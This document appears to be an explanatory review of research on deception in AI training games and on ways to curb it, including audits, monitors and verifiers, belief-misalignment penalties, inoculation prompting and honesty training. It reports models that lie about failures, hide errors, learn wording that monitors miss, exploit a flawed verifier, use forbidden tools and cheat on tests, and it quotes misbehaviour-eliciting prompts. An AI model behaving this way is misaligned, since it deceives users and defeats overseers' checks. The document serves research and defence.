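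A guesser who commits in advance to checking slightly more than 20 per cent of reports can stop the lying. With a fine of 5, this raises the guesser's average from 0.83 to about 0.97 per toss, even after paying for checks that never find a lie. A developer can commit this way by writing the audit rate into the training code, where nobody will reconsider it for each report.

In theory, very rare audits are enough if the fine is large enough. With *B* = 1 and *P* = 100, the threshold is 1 per cent. But a model learns from the rewards it actually receives. If 1 per cent of reports are audited during training and a batch contains 50 lies, there is a 60 per cent chance that none of them is audited, and every lie in that batch will look profitable.

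If the designer knows how many people belong in each category, the threat of an audit can be enough to make them report honestly. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) describes a mechanism in which people report their own ability and the examiner already knows how many people are at each level. If four people are at the top level and five claim to be, the examiner checks the claims. In the only equilibrium, everyone is honest and the examiner checks nobody. The threat is also easier to believe, because a mismatch proves that someone has misreported and gives the examiner a reason to check. A developer who knows how many tasks in a batch are impossible could in principle use the same method on a model's claims of success.

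### Cutting the link between message and reward

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed leaving the environment unchanged and changing which effects of an action count towards the score during training. In their example, an agent can take a long path to an ice cream and earn 1, or a short path and earn 10. A person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent learns to push. If the score is instead calculated as if the person stayed put whatever the agent did, pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent will still use the short path.

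Ward and co-authors applied this method to deception by ignoring the effect of a player's signal on the other player's decision. Sahbane and colleagues tested it in their war game, where weak signallers pretend to be strong to avoid attack. With that effect removed, a weak signaller scores higher by retreating, so training produces an honest policy. The honest policy has an average payoff of 2.8 in the real game, compared with 2.9 for the deceptive policy, because the target now attacks the signaller whenever it is weak.

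The method removes the incentive to inform as well as the incentive to mislead. In another of Sahbane and colleagues' games, a sender sees a number and can affect its reward only through the receiver's guess. One time in ten, the sender would earn more from a particular wrong guess. Once training ignored the message's effect on the guess, every message scored the same, so the sender learned nothing.

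A "shield" worked better there. It started with a policy known to be honest and accepted a higher-scoring one only after checking every possible situation for deception. Checking them all is easy in a game with six situations, but an open conversation has far too many.

Farquhar and colleagues also stress that the designer must know, or be able to simulate, what would have happened without the agent's influence. Even then, an agent with no incentive to cause harm may cause it by accident. In their simulation of a content recommender, the method slowed the drift in users' tastes, but even random recommendations caused some drift. Similarly, an agent that failed to book a flight would no longer gain by claiming success, but it wouldn't gain by admitting failure either.

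### A penalty for false beliefs

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, still scored a model on its effect on the listener but penalised it for making the listener's beliefs less accurate. Their measure, belief misalignment, is the listener's total error about a list of facts after the conversation minus the total before it, divided by the number of times the model spoke.

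Suppose a house has a garden but no garage, and a buyer starts 50 per cent sure that it has each. The buyer's error is 0.5 on each feature, for a total of 1. If the seller's only message raises the buyer's belief in a garage to 90 per cent, the total becomes 1.4 and the misalignment is 0.4. If the seller instead admits there is no garage and the belief falls to 10 per cent, the misalignment is −0.4.

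The measure assumes a credulous listener, which is useful because a suspicious one might discount a lie and so reduce the penalty. It covers misleading true statements as well as lies. Saying nothing about the garage scores 0, which is worse than disclosure but does not count as misleading. Dividing by the number of messages is a more serious weakness, because a seller who told the same lie and then added three harmless messages would reduce the misalignment from 0.4 to 0.1.

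Of five measures compared on 60 conversations, belief misalignment had the highest correlation with people's ratings of deception, at 0.79. Abdulhai and colleagues then used several methods to train Llama-3.1-8B to sell viewings of a house. The table gives results for conversations held out from training.

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Original base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
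| Standard instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning with the penalty | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Abdulhai and colleagues report the fall from 0.49 to 0.11 as a 77.6 per cent reduction, but the reduction is 74 per cent when measured from the base model they actually trained. The average task reward fell by nearly a quarter, which they describe as an insignificant loss of performance. Imitating filtered conversations achieved more than half of the reduction with no loss of reward. The test used the measure that training had optimised, on a single task with a known list of facts, so it doesn't show whether people would find the trained model honest.

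### Paying a monitor to find deception

Li and colleagues train two models together, without needing a list of facts. An agent does a task, and a monitor reads the complete record and either accuses the agent of a specific deception or reports none. A third model, the verifier, has fixed parameters and scores the monitor's claim. A perfect verifier gives *c* for correctly exposing a deception, 0 for correctly finding none and −*c* for anything else. The monitor's reward is this score, and the agent loses *λ* times the score when the verifier upholds an accusation.

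With a perfect verifier, Li and colleagues prove that honesty is the agent's only equilibrium behaviour if an honest policy has the highest true return and, for every deceptive policy,

*λ* × (average verified score) > (its evaluation error) − (the honest policy's evaluation error).

A policy's evaluation error is its observed return minus its true return. In Lang and colleagues' CUDA example, this is 1.5 for the policy that hides errors and 0 for the one that shows them. Half of the attempts fail, so with *c* = 1 the verified score against the hiding policy averages 1/2. The condition becomes *λ*/2 > 1.5, or *λ* > 3. Any *λ* above 2 would be enough here, though, because the condition leaves out the hiding policy's lower true return.

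#### When the verifier is wrong

The guarantee can still hold if the verifier makes some mistakes. A correct claim by the monitor should score at least *c* more than an incorrect one. If the verifier's average score for any claim is off by less than *c*/2, the correct claim still scores higher. The penalty must also be large enough to deter deception despite these errors.

Because the limit applies to the average score, random errors do less damage than systematic ones. A verifier that randomly confuses *c* with −*c* in 10 per cent of judgements is wrong by 0.2*c* on average, which is within the limit. At 25 per cent, it reaches the limit. A verifier that is right about everything except one excuse, which it always accepts, is wrong by 2*c* whenever the agent uses that excuse. The guarantee then fails, however rare the excuse was before training, and the agent can earn more by using it.

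Deliberately weakened verifiers failed to prevent rule-breaking in experiments with SearchQA, where agents must answer questions without using a tool that supplies the answers. One verifier no longer checked that the monitor's quotations were real. It accepted 51 per cent of false accusations, and the agent used the forbidden tool 99.9 per cent of the time. Another verifier, which could not reason before judging, rejected 87 per cent of valid accusations, with the same result. With three intact verifiers, the agent used the tool less than half a per cent of the time. Their measured errors averaged between 0.18*c* and 0.49*c* over many cases, but the theorem requires the limit to hold in every case.

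#### Results with a working verifier

In the role-playing test, a user asks the agent about its hidden motive or about a mistake that only the agent knows it made. The table gives deception rates for that test and rates of forbidden tool use for SearchQA. Li and colleagues began the monitored training from models already trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

| Test and model | Original | After ordinary training | After training with the monitor |
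|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing, Gemma-3-4B | 88.3% | 93.4% | 6.3% |
| Role-playing, Qwen3-4B | 80.9% | 76.7% | 9.4% |
| Role-playing, Qwen3-8B | 69.0% | 30.9% | 7.2% |
| SearchQA, Gemma-3-4B | 0.2% | 99.7% | 0.0% |
| SearchQA, Qwen3-4B | 0.9% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| SearchQA, Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

With an untrained monitor, role-playing deception ranged from 22 per cent for Qwen3-4B to 97 per cent for Qwen3-8B. Agents facing fixed monitors learned wording that the monitors missed, and training then reinforced it. Training the monitor reduced Qwen3-8B's deception to 5.6 per cent, even though the monitor had only 3 billion parameters and was weaker than the agent.

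The SearchQA figures overstate how much deception there was, because using a forbidden tool is disobedient but not in itself deceptive. After ordinary training, the agents passed off the tool's answers as normal search results in only 5 to 15 per cent of cases, and the monitor eliminated these too. The role-playing results are more relevant to deception. Another language model judged them, and it agreed with people on 93 per cent of 480 samples.

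### Poker without bluffs

None of these methods can make honesty optimal in a zero-sum game that requires bluffing unless they change the game. If the game stays the same, a training method that produces an honest player produces a weaker one.

A designer could fine the bettor in the one-bet game 1 chip for every bluff and keep the money, but this wouldn't change how often the bettor bluffs in equilibrium. The fine doesn't affect the caller's payoffs, so the bettor must still bluff with a third of losing hands to keep the caller indifferent between calling and folding. The caller calls one time in three instead of two in three, which offsets the fine for the bettor.

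Honesty becomes optimal once the fine exceeds 2 chips. With a fine of 3, even a successful bluff loses 2, while checking loses 1. Showing the caller the bettor's hand also makes honesty optimal, by changing the information instead of the payoffs. Either change creates a different game from the one that required bluffing. Only winning hands bet, the caller folds to them, and the bettor's average falls from 1/3 of a chip to 0.

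## Keeping a deceptive game in training while limiting its spread

A designer may want the reasoning or negotiating skill that a game teaches and have good reason to keep the deception in the game. Poker without bluffs, for example, gives a model no practice in judging when an opponent is bluffing. The aim is then for the skill to carry over to other settings without the deception.

Experiments support two ways of limiting how far deception spreads from a game. One is to word the training prompt so that it asks for the unwanted behaviour, and the other is to train on general examples of honesty. Nobody appears to have tried either on a model trained to bluff or to play a hidden role. The evidence for choosing particular seats, partners or stopping points is weaker, because it comes from experiments done for other purposes.

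### Asking for the behaviour

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters, aiming to teach it only the capitals. They put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every training example and removed it after training. The model then answered new questions in English, often in capitals. A model trained on the same answers without the instruction learned both habits.

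Tan and colleagues suggest that this works because a model changes less when its training examples are less surprising. The instruction already makes Spanish responses likely, so training puts little pressure on the model to speak Spanish everywhere. The instruction has to describe the behaviour. When they trained on insecure code, "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated emergent misalignment. A longer instruction saying that the model's code often contains subtle errors also worked, but a nearly identical one that didn't mention errors failed. The inoculated models still wrote insecure code. A game designer might welcome the equivalent result, a model that still bluffs at poker but is otherwise unchanged.

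In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) checked whether models still learn useful skills this way. They trained a small Qwen model only on programming answers that passed one visible test by cheating. When the training prompts included an instruction to pass only that test, the model later cheated less and wrote more correct programs than when it was trained without the instruction. With two of the four wordings of the instruction, it even became better at programming than it was before training.

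Instructions that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training usually prevented more of it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. Safety-trained models often refuse a plain instruction to misbehave, and *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) got a stronger response by asking the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor". Models deceive in games with little prompting, as Four Bridges showed, so a game's rules might already work as an inoculation prompt, though this is only a conjecture. Small changes in wording can also matter a great deal. In a test of flattery, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective.

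Both studies trained models to imitate fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, a developer can also use recontextualization, in which the model acts under one prompt and learns under another. A poker model would play a hand with a neutral prompt, and training would then update it as if the prompt had told it to bluff. Tan and colleagues cite a concurrent study that found the method effective at countering models' exploitation of flaws in their instructions or rewards.

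Ordinary inoculation has also worked in reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated on nearly every puzzle while the prompt hinted at a loophole, but almost never did once the hint was removed. In *Shallow Beliefs*, inoculated models that had learned to cheat scored about the same for misalignment as models that had never cheated. The same study trained a model on documents that described cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model defended this belief even in debate, but the documents did not stop misalignment from spreading. Telling a model in general terms that bluffing is acceptable may therefore limit the spread less than saying so in each training prompt.

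*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest parallel to a game that teaches both a skill and a bad habit. The team rewarded a 120-billion-parameter model equally for giving dangerous advice and for following detailed formatting instructions. Inoculation prompting limited the spread of dangerous advice better than the paper's new method, and the formatting skill largely carried over. But in a simpler version that rewarded only dangerous advice, at least one inoculated run still became misaligned without the prompt.

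### What the model takes to be the game

A designer who uses inoculation wants the model to bluff only when playing poker, but the model may wrongly treat other situations as if they were poker and bluff there too.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, came closest to testing permitted lies. They instructed GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions and to handle everything else truthfully, then trained it on its own wrong answers with the same instruction in place. When they later asked it unrelated questions under that instruction, 11.6 per cent of its answers were misaligned, even though the instruction allowed lies only about trivia. The figure was 21.6 per cent when another model had written the lies. The model trained on its own lies did not show the problem under a similar harmless instruction or one asking for right answers. Unlike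 a player in a deceptive game, though, the model had no opponent, no role to hide and no reward for being believed.

Another of their experiments is worrying for role-playing games. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, the model rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without that instruction. When the instruction was "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of those nine models still never claimed to be Hitler, but others did in up to 90 per cent of answers. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back at substantial rates.

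Marking the setting with a made-up word does not solve the problem of spread. O'Brien and colleagues first taught their model that the word marked a setting where AI systems misbehave, then trained it to give risky advice when the word was present. The table gives the share of misaligned answers when the word was absent.

| Prompt | Questions like those in training | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an AI assistant" | 21% | 17% |
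| The same, "in sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| The same, "in simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| The same, "in quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

Before the training on risky advice, all four prompts gave 0 to 2 per cent. A model that had learned to deceive "in a game" could also deceive a user who mentions a simulation, a negotiation exercise or a bet.

These results also weaken the best earlier evidence that permission prevents carry-over. Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment in models trained on insecure code that users requested. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4.1 but framed the test questions as class materials, as the training requests had been. The model gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero.

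The instruction may also teach a model to obey bad requests in general. Wichers and colleagues tested six models, and inoculation made two of them more likely to misbehave when asked to. One of the two also complied more often with unrelated harmful requests. The researchers suggest adding examples of refusals to the training data.

### Choosing seats and partners

In Werewolf, a designer could train the model only as a villager and have frozen models play the wolves. The model would still practise detecting lies but would get little reward for telling them. He et al. trained their model on both sides instead, but their results make this approach look promising. After reinforcement learning, 63 per cent of seers disclosed what they had learned, up from 35 per cent, and only the majority side's gains held up against a new opponent.

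However, training only the majority does not always reward openness. In Spyfall, everyone except the spy knows a secret location and must prove that they know it without revealing it. The rate at which He and colleagues' model gave the location away fell from 38 per cent before training to 8 per cent after 180 updates. A designer who wants to reward disclosure should therefore choose which seats to train by the behaviour each seat rewards, not by which team is larger.

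Self-play trains the deceivers along with everyone else, and avoiding it may not hurt performance much. The best model in He et al. controlled one seat beside frozen teammates and won 54.4 per cent of new games. A model that controlled its whole team won about 47 per cent. The self-play version reached 42.8 per cent after 40 updates and broke down around the 90th.

Varied opponents would probably help a villager learn skills that work against anyone, but they could also help a wolf learn deception that transfers, which the designer wants to avoid. He et al. suggest that models may need a diverse pool of opponents to learn such deception.

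Sceptical partners help only if their scepticism makes honesty advantageous. In Four Bridges, players often doubted honest warnings, and someone entered the death room in 88 per cent of the games where the informed player was honest. When Casey and colleagues told everyone that one player knew which room was deadly, someone entered it in only one of the 229 games where that player was honest. Most models also became more honest, though Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 still deceived at high rates. The experiment tested models that had already been trained, so it doesn't show what they would learn from training with such partners. Telling partners that someone is informed also changes what players know, though not how the game is scored.

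### Adding honesty training

General honesty training can reduce deception in tasks very different from its examples. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had seven open models manage a simulated portfolio after receiving a private tip about a merger. A model could trade on the tip, hide this in its report and then deny it when a manager asked directly. Single models did all three in 31 per cent of runs, and teams of three agents did so in 62 per cent. The researchers then trained the models on examples of disclosing harmful instructions and admitting earlier dishonesty, none of them about trading. The rates fell to 16 per cent for single models and 30 per cent for teams.

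Much of the improvement came from teams trading on the tip less often, rather than reporting more honestly. They traded on it in 68 per cent of runs before the training and 37 per cent after. If the teams that still traded had lied as often as before, the rate of persistent deception would have fallen to about 34 per cent, close to the actual 30. In a second stage, a smaller honesty-trained model guided each model's answers word by word, which reduced the deception rates to 6 per cent for single models and 15 per cent for teams.

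None of these models had first learned to deceive in a game, so the experiment doesn't show that honesty training can undo such a habit. Honesty training may also weaken play that the designer wants to keep. In Four Bridges, it cut Qwen3.6-27B's deception rate from 86 to 6 per cent, but the share of games in which the model got a food room to itself also fell, from 80 to 37 per cent. A designer who needs the model to keep bluffing well would have to measure that loss.

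The timing of the extra data seems to matter. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When a fifth of the data was insecure code, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but the rate was 22.3 per cent when the prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string. Training on insecure code first and then on 10,000 helpful conversations reduced the rate under that prompt to 0.41 per cent. This may not work as well for a deceptive game, because the conversations were examples of general good behaviour and the original fault was bad code rather than bluffing.

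### When to stop, and what to check

Longer training can make a model better at the games it trains on but worse at new ones, as happened to He and colleagues' model between 180 and 240 updates. Stopping when results on new games start to fall preserves more of the model's skill at them.

No fixed number of updates is safe for every run. When He and colleagues repeated their training, performance on new games peaked at 51.4 per cent after only 60 updates. O'Brien and colleagues found that bad behaviour appeared at very different times in otherwise identical runs. Wichers and colleagues saw signs that inoculation weakens with longer training in two of their four settings.

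Developers therefore need to test honesty outside the game at every saved checkpoint. The tests should count omissions as well as lies, and should include prompts that resemble the game. They also need enough questions to catch rare faults, since a fault that appears in 0.41 per cent of answers would go unseen in about two thirds of tests with 100 answers.

### An experiment that could measure carry-over

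A sound experiment would train copies of one model on the same game and change only whether deception raises the expected payoff. The coin game with the fine allows this without changing its rules, because a false "heads" gains on average against a frozen guesser who looks one time in ten and loses on average against one who looks half the time. Two copies could train with the same prompts, payoffs and number of updates, and only one would learn that lying is worthwhile. The coin game is too simple to teach much else, so researchers should repeat the comparison in a game with real conversation, again varying how often frozen partners check what they hear.

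Researchers could test inoculation by training two more copies of the model in a game that rewards lying. One copy would get a prompt that permits bluffing in this game, and the other would get a prompt of similar length that doesn't mention bluffing.

Each version needs several runs with different random seeds, because thousands of answers from one run are still evidence about only one model. If deception spreads in one run out of five, three runs will miss it about half the time, and ten runs about one time in nine. The researchers should also fix the stopping rule in advance or, as He and colleagues suggest, use a separate set of games to choose the checkpoint.

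The tests below run from the nearest to the game to the farthest from it.

| Test | What a difference between the copies would suggest |
|---|---|
| The same game with new opponents | The skill does not depend on the training partners |
| A different game that rewards deception | The model is better at misleading in general |
| A game in which honesty pays best | Deception has become a habit |
| Advice to a customer who is not playing a game | The model is more willing to mislead users |
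| A report on a task the model failed | The willingness extends to its own work |
| Open questions on unrelated subjects | The model's general character has changed |

Researchers should run each test with a neutral prompt, with the training prompt, and with prompts that share some of its words. They should count only the difference between the copy that learned to lie and the copy that learned honesty as carry-over. If both copies became more evasive with customers, reinforcement learning in general would be the more likely cause.

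### Grading the research by risk

An experiment like this deliberately trains a model to deceive. The European Union's AI Act bans certain harmful deceptive systems but exempts research done before a product reaches the market. In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) propose filling this gap with four "Deception Research Levels", modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for germs.

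The level depends on what the research could enable, whatever the researchers intend. Reviewers would score how many ethical principles misuse could violate, how severe and reversible the harm would be, how many people it could reach, and how vulnerable those people are. The worst score sets the level. Level 1 covers brief deception that researchers reveal immediately, and requires ordinary documentation. Level 2 covers longer deception in a bounded or consensual setting, and adds access controls. Level 3 covers deception that could cause serious or lasting harm, and requires researchers to develop ways to detect the deception while they develop it. Level 4 covers methods designed to evade detection or cause irreversible harm, and requires outside security audits and notice to regulators.

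Training a model on Werewolf against other programs would probably start at level 2. But Starace and colleagues argue that deceptive techniques from games transfer directly to fraud and disinformation. If reviewers accepted that and graded each project by its worst score, much ordinary game research could be graded level 3 or 4, and the grades would no longer separate dangerous work from routine work. The argument for transfer rests on a review of 18 papers, which found similar methods in games and in harmful uses but did not measure whether a model trained on one becomes more deceptive in the other.

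Starace and colleagues also write that deception "resists every available method of removal", citing a study in which researchers planted hidden behaviours. Onyame and colleagues' results suggest this is too pessimistic about deception that nobody planted.

The scheme could also miss the designer described here. A developer who uses Werewolf to teach reasoning may not think of the work as deception research, and so may never ask which level applies. Starace and colleagues recognise that deception can emerge without anyone intending it, but grading a research project this way depends on someone noticing that it involves deception.
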